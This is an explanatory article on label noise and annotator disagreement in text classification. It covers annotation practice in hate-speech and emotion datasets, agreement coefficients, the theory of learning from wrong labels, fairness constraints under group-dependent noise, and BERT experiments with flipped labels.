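# Label noise and inconsistent annotation in text classification: effects on performance and bias

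## How texts are labelled and how labels go wrong

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, offensive or harmless comments, and sports or political news. Most classifiers are trained on examples. People read thousands of texts and assign each one a category, called its label, and a training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. These labelled texts form the training set. Developers keep a separate labelled collection, the test set, to measure how well the program classifies texts it has never processed. The test set's labels are treated as the correct answers, and researchers call them reference labels or gold labels.

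Some labels in a text classification dataset are wrong, and others depend on who annotated the text. Label noise is the share and pattern of labels that differ from the correct ones. Wrong labels in the training set push the classifier towards wrong answers, while those in the test set cause right answers to be counted as mistakes. The damage depends on where the wrong labels come from and which texts they are on.

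### From instructions to a label

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets to check how well Twitter enforced its own rules. They turned the platform's policy into a codebook with three categories. "Hate" meant an attack on a protected group, such as a race, religion or gender, or incitement to violence against it. "Offensive" meant abuse, profanity or insults not aimed at a protected group, and "neutral" covered the rest. Three native speakers labelled each tweet independently, and the team used the majority label. When all three chose different labels, the annotators discussed the tweet. The lead researcher also reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hate, and corrected the label where the policy called for it. To catch annotators who had stopped reading, the team hid four tweets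 with known labels in each batch of 2,500, and anyone who mislabelled one had to redo the batch.

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had three people label each of 58,000 Reddit comments, choosing among 27 emotions and "neutral". They added two more annotators when no two of the three agreed. Annotators could also mark a comment as too hard to label. At least two people chose the same label for 94% of the comments, but three did so for only 31%.

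In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) paid five American annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to mark each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. One tweet, which the researchers reworded slightly to protect its author, read "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". Three annotators found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, so its majority label is "not offensive". All five gave that same label to a tweet about what a great day it was to be alive. Anyone who receives only the final labels cannot tell that annotators disagreed about the first tweet but not the second.

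The label also depends a good deal on the procedure. If the project had picked only three of those five people at random, there would have been a three in ten chance of including both objectors and labelling the tweet offensive. Under the Tonneau codebook, the tweet could not count as hate, since a broadcaster is not a protected group. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compares the Jigsaw collection of online comments with two other datasets. In the Jigsaw collection, the label is the proportion of annotators who objected, which here would be 0.4.

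Carelessness probably does not explain the two objections in a three-to-two split. Leonardelli and colleagues planted a tweet with a known answer in every group of five, discarded the group if the worker mislabelled that tweet, and dropped workers who scored below 70% on the planted tweets. Even so, 43% of the tweets had a unanimous label and 28% split three to two. The split share is higher than it would be for ordinary Twitter because the team deliberately oversampled tweets on which trial classifiers disagreed. When they read the split tweets, they found missing context, anger not directed at anyone in particular, and many rhetorical questions.

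### Why labels differ

People often call all such differences noise. At least four separate things go by that name.

One source of wrong labels is a slip by the annotator. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and had them write a reason for each label. For a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose "follows", explaining that the speaker does not understand. Neither sentence has a speaker, and the reason seems to belong to another item. When the annotators saw it again at least a month later, all four rejected it, including the one who wrote it. Overall, they upheld 1,712 (89%) of their own 1,933 explanations.

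Annotators who misread the instructions make more consistent errors than those who slip occasionally. For example, an annotator on the Twitter project might take "hate" to mean any nasty personal remark and mark "You're a bumbling fool" as hate. The codebook reserves that category for attacks on protected groups, so the annotator would mislabel every similar insult in the batch. The lead researcher's review would catch this error. But if all three annotators read "hate" too narrowly, the review would miss the resulting errors, because tweets that nobody marked as hate never reached the reviewer. Sometimes the instructions are unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Berlin decided ...". An annotator tagging names could label Berlin as a place or an organisation, and neither choice is a misreading unless the guidelines specify which to use.

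Standards also vary between annotators and change over time. In the project behind *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two who had worked on the earlier round. The newcomer marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, against 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two, and the rate of agreement among all the annotators fell from 62% to 39%. The newcomer may have understood the question but applied a different threshold. When one person labels a large part of a dataset, that person's threshold becomes the dataset's. Arhin and colleagues found that a single annotator contributed to 28% of the final labels in HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. Training also changes how annotators label. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes annotators in Myanmar whose agreement rose from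 68.75% to 93% over four rounds with feedback from their peers. If a project keeps the labels from its first round, they follow an older standard than the rest.

Annotators can also disagree legitimately, when the text or the category is open to more than one reading and each label is defensible. The Fox News tweet is arguably an example. Another is a comment containing a slur that the insulted group has reclaimed, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, tried to measure how much of a project's disagreement is legitimate. Three annotators answered a series of questions about what each Reddit comment implied, and later reviewed 47 English comments to resolve their differences. Depending on the question, they attributed 2% to 21% of the answers to error and up to 19% to differing but valid readings. In up to 34% of cases,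 the answers differed but were all correct at once. The sample is small, and the annotators were judging their own work.

### Why the boundary is disputed

Barbara Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) is the best-known statement of the view that disagreement is information. Plank, a computational linguist, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the differing views cannot all hold. She accepts that people make mistakes, and that a single truth makes sense for questions on which they largely agree, such as whether "learn" is a verb. She treats toxicity as a different sort of question, and a majority vote on whether a comment is toxic discards what the minority noticed. Arhin and colleagues illustrate the same contrast by observing that a kayak is a kayak in every context, while whether a remark is an insult may depend on the context.

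Others hold that a task should have one answer, at least when someone has to act on it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) places hate speech somewhere between objective and subjective questions, but argues that training data for detection models needs some objectivity to be consistent. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) adds that the reliability of labels limits measurable performance, since a classifier cannot be expected to agree with people more than they agree with one another. Its six annotators agreed very little on 469 tweets. A platform that must decide whether to remove a tweet also has a practical reason to want one answer, and a written policy gives it grounds for choosing one.

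Whether a label is wrong depends largely on whether the category is defined by a rule or by the reader's reaction. Even when that is settled, it can be hard to tell an error from a valid label. One item in the Weber-Genzel study pairs a price of "5 or 6 cents" for a newspaper insert with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three judges found the reasoning sound. The study counts the label as an error because the annotator withdrew it, whereas a majority vote of the other judges would make it valid.

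Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, met the same difficulty in statistical form. They model the propensity of annotator $i$ to label text $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ as a sum,

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ stands for the true label, $\beta_j$ for the difficulty of the text, $\rho_i$ for the annotator's standing tendencies and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for a momentary lapse. Where readers may legitimately differ, they add a term $\delta_{ij}$ for the annotator's own reading of that text. They then analysed the Weber-Genzel labels under both assumptions. With the consensus label as the truth, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. With each annotator's own later verdict as the truth, ambiguous items had lower odds of error than the rest (a ratio of 0.68). The ninefold figure is partly built in, because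 the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, but the reversal shows how far an error count depends on a prior decision about what is true.

### Patterns of noise

Researchers who study the effect of wrong labels usually set the question of causes aside and describe which texts the errors hit. Uniform noise strikes every text with the same probability, whatever its class or wording. Class-dependent noise has a probability that depends only on the true class. The standard description for both is the transition matrix, a table of flip probabilities in which each entry gives the chance that a text of one true class receives a particular label. Here is an invented example for annotators who miss a good many offensive comments and seldom object to harmless ones:

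| True class | Labelled offensive | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If annotators miss 30 of the 100 offensive comments in a set of 1,000 and wrongly mark 18 of the 900 harmless ones as offensive, they make 48 errors, a rate of 4.8%. The dataset then has 88 comments labelled offensive. Uniform noise at the same rate would lose about 5 offensive comments and add about 43 harmless ones, for a total near 138, of which almost a third would be wrong. An overall error rate is therefore not very informative by itself when one class is rare.

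With more than two classes, a text can be mislabelled in more than one way. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, define uniform noise at level $\varepsilon$ over $k$ classes so that each wrong label has probability $\varepsilon/(k-1)$. In "single-flip" noise, one wrong label has the full probability $\varepsilon$. They make the usual assumption that the correct label remains the most likely one for every class. This can hold even when most labels are wrong. At 70% uniform noise over four classes, the correct label still has a probability of 0.30, against 0.23 for each wrong one.

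A single matrix cannot represent text-dependent noise, whose probability varies with the wording. Zhu and colleagues used Hausa and Yorùbá news texts labelled by rule, for instance with a list of African countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". Such a rule tends to mislabel the same kinds of text, for example football reports that name a capital. About half the Hausa training labels and a third of the Yorùbá ones were wrong.

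Group-dependent noise is more frequent for texts by or about one group of people. Suppose annotators mislabel as harmful 10% of harmless comments in African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 2% of other harmless comments. If a tenth of the harmless comments are in that dialect, the pooled matrix gives an error rate of 2.8% for harmless comments, and only separate matrices for each group show the fivefold difference.

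Slips probably come closest to uniform noise. A misreading or a stricter standard tends to push labels in one direction, so the resulting noise is at least class-dependent. Noise from ambiguity depends on the particular text.

### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the classifier's answer matches the reference label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are offensive, and a classifier flags 90 comments, 60 of them offensive. It has missed 40 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 93%. A program that never flagged anything would get 90%. On Twitter, where Tonneau and colleagues found 0.29% of tweets hateful, the same program would get 99.7%.

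F1 is a stricter measure for a rare class. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag (60 of 90), with recall, the share of offensive texts that the classifier finds (60 of 100):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.63.$$

A program that never flags anything has an F1 of zero. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative texts that the classifier marks as positive, here 30 of 900, or 3.3%. It matters mostly to the people whose harmless comments get flagged.

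All these scores measure agreement with the reference labels, whether or not those labels are correct. A classifier that judged all 1,000 comments correctly would score 95.2% for accuracy but only 0.74 for F1 against the noisy labels in the table above.

### Measuring agreement

Since nobody has an independent record of the correct labels, projects usually report how far their annotators agree. The simple percentage flatters them, because two people who both say "harmless" most of the time will often agree by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for that. Cohen's kappa, the usual one for two annotators, is

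$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each annotator kept the same overall habits but assigned the labels at random. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 comments:

| | B: offensive | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If two annotators label 100 comments as "offensive" or "harmless" and agree on 85, their observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. One labels 25% of the comments offensive and the other 20%. By chance, both would choose "offensive" with probability 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 and "harmless" with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.65. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)$ = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common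 convention, values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as moderate.

When the offensive class is rare, two annotators can agree on almost every post and still have a kappa of zero. The paper on Myanmar gives an extreme example in which only one of 100 posts is hateful. One annotator finds it and the other marks everything harmless, so they agree on the 99 easy posts and disagree on the only difficult one. Chance agreement is also 0.99 (1.00 × 0.99), so kappa is zero.

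Low kappa on a rare class can still reflect a real problem. Tonneau and colleagues also had annotators mark scams and adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both, but kappa averaged 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were rarer, which lowers kappa, but the researchers also judged them harder to label consistently. For the main three-way choice between hate, offensive and neutral, they used Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to three or more annotators, and got 0.50. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also handles missing answers and partial disagreement between labels.

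None of these coefficients measures correctness, so two annotators who share a misreading can reach a kappa of 1. A low value can come from carelessness or from legitimate disagreement. On questions about what the English comments in ToxiREX implied, kappa ranged from −0.15 to 0.50. Yet when the annotators reviewed a subset, their answers were the same or jointly correct at least 72% of the time on every question they checked.

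## What theory predicts about learning from wrong labels

A training procedure receives only the labels that annotators gave, so a classifier learns to predict the annotators' answers, including the wrong ones. The amount of harm depends mainly on whether the most common answer for each kind of text is still correct.

### The basic formula

Take all comments with a particular wording, and let $p$ be the share of them that are truly offensive. Annotators label an offensive comment harmless with probability $a$, and a harmless one offensive with probability $b$. The comments labelled offensive are then the offensive ones that annotators caught, $(1-a)p$, plus the harmless ones they got wrong, $b(1-p)$. Together their share is

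$$q = (1-a)p + b(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)p.$$

Given enough examples, a flexible classifier comes to estimate $q$. It makes the fewest mistakes against its labels by flagging a comment whenever $q$ exceeds one half. Solving $q = 1/2$ for $p$ gives the true probability at which it starts to flag:

$$p^* = \frac{1/2 - b}{1 - a - b}.$$

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derives this threshold for class-dependent noise, where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every text. With correct labels, $p^*$ is one half, and any other value means the noise has moved the line between flagged and unflagged comments. The formula requires $a + b$ to be below 1. At exactly 1, $q$ equals $b$ whatever the comment contains, so a classifier can learn nothing from the labels.

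### Uniform noise

If both kinds of error are equally likely, $b = a$, and the formula simplifies to

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2a)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) includes this short derivation. As long as the noise rate $a$ is below one half, the observed probability $q$ and the true probability $p$ lie on the same side of one half, so the threshold does not change. But noise moves every comment's probability closer to the threshold. At 20% noise, a comment with a true probability of 0.9 has an observed probability of 0.74.

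Uniform label noise increases the amount of data needed. Suppose that 60% of comments with a certain word are offensive, and the training procedure has to establish that this is more than half. In a sample of $n$ comments, the observed share typically differs from the true one by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 comments, that is 5 points, or half of the 10-point lead over 50%. With 20% uniform noise, the expected share of offensive labels is 56%, so the lead is only 6 points, and the same confidence takes 278 comments. In general, noise at rate $a$ multiplies the number of comments needed by about $1/(1-2a)^2$, which is 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%.

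Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, introduced uniform noise to the mathematical theory of learning. They proved that a learner can succeed at any noise rate $a$ below one half, and can estimate the rate knowing only that it is below one half. In the restatement of their result in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, the number of examples that suffices grows as a polynomial in $1/(1-2a)$. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) studies the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a text the majority label among the most similar training texts. Uniform noise multiplies the part of this classifier's error that comes from random variation in the sample by $1/(1-2a)^2$ and leaves the other main part unchanged. Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee for class-dependent noise, with rates $a$ and $b$, that implies a similar factor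 of $1/(1-a-b)^2$.

With more than two classes, the correct class's lead can shrink much further. In the earlier example of 70% noise over four classes, it shrinks to a fifteenth of its size without noise.

These results apply to classifiers that can represent $q$ accurately, which some common methods cannot do. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes in a ratio of nine to one and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The error of linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight line, stayed above the lowest possible error of 7.0% however much data it had. The method estimates how common each class is from the labels, and after the flips the rare class appears to make up 34% of the data instead of 10%. The nearest-neighbour classifier came close to the minimum error. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a result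 that, for some datasets, even uniform noise reduces linear classifiers trained with convex losses, which include several standard methods, to something like random guessing.

### Errors in one direction

Suppose annotators miss 30% of offensive comments and never label harmless ones offensive, so that $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$. The threshold rises to $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$. Comments with a true probability of 0.65 have an observed probability of 0.46, and the classifier lets them through although about two in three are offensive. More data does not help, because the classifier already estimates $q$ correctly. The invented table in the previous section, with $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.02$, gives nearly the same threshold.

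A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct this easily. In *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019) recommend training on the noisy labels and moving the cut-off on $q$ from one half to $(1-a+b)/2$, here 0.35. They add that the correction magnifies any error in the estimate of $q$ by $1/(1-a-b)$, here 1.4. Natarajan and colleagues change the training instead. They give mistakes on comments labelled offensive a weight of 0.65 and mistakes on comments labelled harmless a weight of 0.35, since a "harmless" label may hide an offensive comment. They also give a modified loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. With these methods they exceeded 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset in which 40% of the labels were wrong.

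The difficulty is finding $a$ and $b$. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck, since most corrections need the error rates, and proposes a loss that doesn't need them. Natarajan and colleagues tune the unknown rates on held-out data. Another common approach uses anchor points, which are texts whose true class is certain. If a comment is certainly offensive, then $p = 1$ and $q = 1 - a$, so the share of such comments that annotators labelled harmless estimates $a$. Similarly, the share of certainly harmless comments that they labelled offensive estimates $b$.

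### The same error rate in different patterns

The formula holds for each kind of text separately, so $a$ and $b$ can differ between groups of authors or between wordings. Suppose annotators mark a random 10% of one group's harmless comments as toxic. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$ for that group, and the threshold moves to $0.4/0.9 = 0.44$. The classifier wrongly flags only the group's comments whose true probability of being toxic is between 0.44 and 0.50.

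Now suppose that the errors all fall on harmless comments containing a particular dialect word, and that annotators mark 60% of those as toxic. For comments with the word, $q = 0.6 + 0.4p$, which is above one half even when $p$ is zero, so the classifier flags all of them, although annotators mislabeled only 60% of the harmless ones. If the word occurs in a sixth of the group's harmless comments, the overall label error rate is again 10%, but the classifier now flags nearly 17% of the group's harmless comments because of one word.

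| Pattern of errors | $a$ | $b$ | The classifier flags when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 30% of offensive comments missed | 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10% of a group's harmless comments marked toxic | 0 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 40% of harmless comments with a dialect word marked toxic | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 60% of harmless comments with a dialect word marked toxic | 0 | 0.60 | always flags |

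Uniform noise at 20% has at least twice as many errors as the 10% cases but does the least lasting damage. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to harm without knowing where the errors are.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned this observation into a general theorem. For each text they measure the fraction of the correct label's lead that remains after the noise. With two classes this is $(q - \frac{1}{2})/(p - \frac{1}{2})$, or zero if $q$ and $p$ are on opposite sides of one half. For a comment with $p = 0.1$, the random 10% pattern gives $q = 0.19$, and 78% of the lead remains. If the comment contains the dialect word, $q$ is 0.64 and none of the lead remains. A classifier needs more data when the remaining lead is small but positive. If it is zero, no amount of noisy data reliably helps, and the share of such texts limits how low an error a learner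 can guarantee.

They also prove that ignoring the noise and training as usual is nearly optimal in the worst case, for a learner who knows nothing about the errors except how much signal survives. This does not conflict with the corrections above, which use knowledge of $a$ and $b$. Ignoring the noise worked well for them on CIFAR-N, a set of images labeled by fallible human annotators. A simple linear classifier, built on image features that a network had learned without any labels, gave the best results on that benchmark at the time.

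### Noise on hard texts

Annotators make most of their mistakes on difficult items. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) describes a case in which such mistakes do not make the trained classifier worse on average. In its main example, a share $p$ of the lesions that look a certain way on video are malignant. If a clinician calls such a lesion malignant with the same probability $p$, the label is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for clear cases and one half for the most doubtful ones. But the clinician's labels have the same statistical relation to the videos as the true diagnoses do, since in both sets a lesion of this appearance is labelled malignant with probability $p$. The two datasets are therefore equally informative and on average yield equally good classifiers. In a simulated dataset of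 500 items, 24% of the labels were wrong in this way.

Several such label sets can be better than one set of true labels, because the votes on an item show how uncertain its label is. A label that records the distribution of votes is called a soft label. Ahfock and McLachlan tested this on breast cancer records, with simulated annotators and 50 training cases. True labels gave an average test error of 13.3%, while votes from five annotators with only rough knowledge of the probabilities gave 9.8%.

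Part of this advantage comes from the model itself, in which several annotators cannot be less informative than one set of true labels. Ahfock and McLachlan acknowledge this and cite experiments in which annotators were less informative. They also assume that annotators make errors independently.

Noise on hard texts can improve a classifier. Cannings and colleagues consider annotators who favour the likelier label more strongly than the true labels do. For example, if 60% of comments with some wording are offensive, annotators might mark 70% of comments with that wording as offensive. The classifier should flag the wording in either case, and the noisy labels make that easier to learn. The result requires that the more common label for each wording stay the same. If annotators mark every doubtful comment as offensive, a wording with $p = 0.4$ may get $q = 0.6$, and the classifier flags comments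 that are mostly harmless.

### Why text-dependent noise has no general correction

Some text-dependent noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. If the error probability varies from text to text but is below one half and the same for both classes, $q$ stays on the correct side of one half for each text. Difficult or badly written comments could produce this kind of noise.

The trouble starts when $a$ and $b$ vary independently with the wording. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that no method can then recover the truth from noisy labels alone. Their proof constructs two different worlds that produce identical data. Here it is with numbers, for comments that contain some ambiguous phrase:

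- In one world, 62.5% of these comments are offensive, and annotators miss a fifth of the offensive ones. They mark $0.625 \times 0.8 = 50\%$ as offensive.
- In the other, 37.5% are offensive, and annotators object to a fifth of the harmless ones. They mark $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 50\%$ as offensive.

The right decision is to flag these comments in the first world and leave them alone in the second. Annotators' labels are the same in both, however many a developer collects. Anchor points do not help, because the error rate on this phrase cannot be inferred from error rates on clear cases. Im and Grigas show that for every method there is a world in which its expected error exceeds the minimum by at least $\rho/16$, where $\rho$ is the largest value that $a + b$ may take for any text. At $\rho = 0.4$ this is 2.5 percentage points. To tell the two worlds apart, someone has to check a sample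 of these comments carefully or justify an assumption about how annotators treat the phrase.

### Wrong labels in the test set

If a test set has two classes and a share $e$ of its labels are wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy $A$ agrees with the reference label in two situations. Either both are right, with probability $A(1-e)$, or both are wrong, with probability $(1-A)e$. Its measured accuracy is therefore

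$$A(1-e) + (1-A)e = e + A(1-2e).$$

At $e = 0.05$, a classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and a perfect one scores 95%. Cannings and colleagues give the same relation in terms of error rates, so anyone who knows $e$ can calculate the true score from the measured one. Since measured accuracy rises with true accuracy, uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers, apart from chance variation. But it narrows the gaps between them, by a tenth at this noise rate, so comparing classifiers of similar accuracy takes a larger test set.

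Class-dependent label errors can change how classifiers rank, even when the errors are random within each class. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are offensive. Classifier X misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 15 harmless comments, for 25 mistakes. Classifier Y misses 30 and wrongly flags none, for 30 mistakes. If annotators label a random 30% of the offensive comments harmless, X should appear to make 49 mistakes and Y only 42, because correctly flagging an offensive comment that the annotators missed counts as a mistake, and X flags more of these comments than Y.

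Rankings can also be wrong when a classifier makes the same errors as the annotators. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, and the only wrong labels are on 50 harmless dialect comments that annotators marked as toxic. One classifier judges all 50 correctly and makes 50 mistakes elsewhere, so its true accuracy is 95%, but it scores 90% against the labels. Another has learned to flag the dialect, so it gets those 50 wrong. It makes 30 mistakes elsewhere, which gives it a true accuracy of 92% but a score of 97%. This can easily happen, because developers usually split one labelled collection into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same annotators' errors. A neural network that memorises random wrong labels gains no such advantage, because the random errors in the test set are on different texts.

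### Fairness constraints on noisy labels

Shared errors also distort comparisons between groups. In the dialect word example, suppose the group wrote 600 harmless comments, 100 of which contained the word. Annotators marked 60 of those 100 as toxic, and the classifier flags all 100 but no other harmless comment. Its true false positive rate is 100 in 600, or 17%. Measured against the annotators' labels, the rate is 40 in 540, or 7%, because 60 of the wrongful flags count as correct.

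Developers who find a gap between groups sometimes retrain the classifier under a constraint, such as equal recall or equal false positive rates across groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows how this can backfire when one group's labels are noisier. Suppose half the comments in each of two groups are offensive, and a classifier flags 90% of offensive and 10% of harmless comments in both groups. Group A's labels are correct, but annotators have flipped 30% of group B's labels at random. Only 70% of the group B comments labeled offensive are then truly offensive, so measured recall is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$ for group B and 90% for group A, although the classifier treats the two groups identically.

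Under an equal-recall constraint, the developer must close this imaginary gap. If the classifier applies the same rule to both groups, it can satisfy the constraint only by flagging harmless comments as often as offensive ones, which makes it useless. Wang and colleagues prove this for any amount of uniform noise in one of two otherwise identical groups. If the classifier can apply a different rule to each group, it can comply by missing more of group A's offensive comments.

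They found similar damage on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of personal records, after flipping 30% of the women's labels. Requiring equal recall for men and women reduced accuracy, compared with unconstrained training on the same labels, from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels were correct. The men's false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%. In their other experiments, estimating each group's error rates and correcting for them often helped, but on a credit dataset of only 1,000 records, one of their two corrections made the gap between groups about four times as large.

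Wang and colleagues note earlier work in which fairness constraints improved accuracy when the noise was the same for all groups. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, are also more optimistic, because they assume more. In their model, an unbiased true label exists that satisfies the chosen fairness condition, and a biased labeller stays as close to it as a certain amount of bias permits. If the condition is demographic parity, meaning that a classifier flags the same share of each group, the labeller multiplies the odds of "toxic" by one fixed factor for every comment from the disfavoured group. A factor of 2 turns a probability of 0.10 into 0.18 and lowers the threshold for flagging from a true probability of one half to one third. To undo this, their procedure gives more weight to the group's comments labelled harmless and less to those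 labelled toxic, then retrains and adjusts the weights until the flagging rates match.

Unlike equal recall, demographic parity can be checked using only the classifier's decisions, so noisy labels cannot distort the measurement. But if one group's comments in the dataset really do contain more abuse, the procedure will push errors in the other direction. It also does not fit the dialect-word case, where annotators mislabel one set of comments and label the rest correctly. A single weight for the whole group would make the classifier more lenient towards all the group's comments, including abusive ones, and might still leave it flagging the word. Jiang and Nachum acknowledge that the true labels cannot be recovered without some assumption about the labeller.

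### What the theory assumes

Most of these results treat each label as a separate random event. But annotators have lasting habits, and when one person labels much of a dataset, as in HateXplain, that person's misreading can act like the dialect-word pattern. The threshold results also assume enough data and a classifier flexible enough to learn $q$, an assumption that is least plausible for rare wordings.

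The parameters $a$ and $b$ are probabilities that a label differs from the true label, so they are meaningful only if a true label exists. If readers' reactions define "offensive", none of the five annotators of the Fox News tweet made an error, and a method that "corrects" the two who objected would remove accurate information about them.

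## Experiments that train classifiers on wrong labels

In theory, scattered wrong labels mostly increase the amount of data a classifier needs, but when wrong labels outnumber correct ones for some kind of text, the classifier learns to repeat the errors. To test this, researchers take texts whose labels they trust, make some of the training labels wrong, and train a classifier on them. They then compare its score on test texts with unchanged labels to the score of the same classifier trained on the original labels.

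In most experiments, a program adds the wrong labels. For example, it might pick 40% of the training texts at random and give each one a wrong label, so the researchers know the exact rate and pattern of errors. Other experiments use real mistakes made by people or automatic rules. These experiments need the mistaken label and a later correction for the same text, and few text datasets contain both.

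Most classifiers in these experiments build on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or on similar models. BERT first learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task.

### The training curve

Training goes through the labelled texts several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. For each text, the classifier assigns a probability to every class. The loss on that text is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to its label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the losses, so labels with low probabilities affect it most.

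Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 108,000 news items from AG-News, a four-topic benchmark, after replacing 40% of the labels at random. Accuracy on correctly labelled test items rose quickly to a peak, then fell as BERT began to memorise the wrong labels in its training set. BERT scored 92.4% when they stopped training near the peak and 84.5% when they continued until the loss stopped falling. With 70% of the labels wrong, these scores were 85.5% and 43.8%.

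Classifiers learn the correct patterns first because these lower the loss on many texts at once. For example, thousands of sports reports labelled "sports" have words in common that the classifier can link to the label. If a sports report is randomly labelled "business", similar reports have a different label, so the classifier can lower the loss on that report only by learning something peculiar to it. Once the classifier has learned the shared patterns, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, and further training fits them one by one. New texts that resemble a memorised text may then get the same wrong label.

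Early stopping ends training before this happens. The developer sets aside some labelled texts as a validation set, tests the classifier on them at intervals, and keeps the version with the best score. An earlier BERT study by Tänzer, Ruder and Rei used correct labels for this check, which a developer with a noisy dataset may not have. Zhu and colleagues used validation labels with the same noise as the training labels. Compared with using correct validation labels, this usually lowered accuracy by less than half a point when uniform noise was below 60%, or when noise that always flips a class to one other class was below 40%. At higher rates, it lowered accuracy by about two points. Random errors in the validation labels, like those in a test set, don't change which version scores higher, so the noisy score peaks at about the same time as the true one.

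### Random flips and keyword rules

The same study included IMDB film reviews, which are either positive or negative, and the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines that keyword rules had labelled. The table gives BERT's accuracy on correct test labels.

| Training labels | Stopped early | Trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News, correct | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| AG-News, 40% wrong at random | 92.4% | 84.5% |
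| AG-News, 70% wrong at random | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| IMDB, correct | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| IMDB, 40% wrong at random | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Yorùbá, correct | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Yorùbá, 33% wrong by rule | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa, correct | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| Hausa, 50% wrong by rule | 47.0% | 47.0% |

With early stopping, 70% random noise lowered BERT's score on AG-News by about 9 points. Labels from keyword rules lowered its score on Hausa by almost 37 points, although a smaller share of them was wrong. Early stopping made no difference on Hausa, so the damage must have occurred before memorisation of individual texts could have had much effect.

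Unlike random flips, the Hausa errors are concentrated in certain topics. For the topic "Nigeria", wrong labels outnumber right ones, partly because the rules often give that label to political stories. The rules also give the label "world" to many stories on other topics. These errors break the usual assumption that the correct label is the most common one in every class. A classifier that reproduces these labels will misclassify the same stories.

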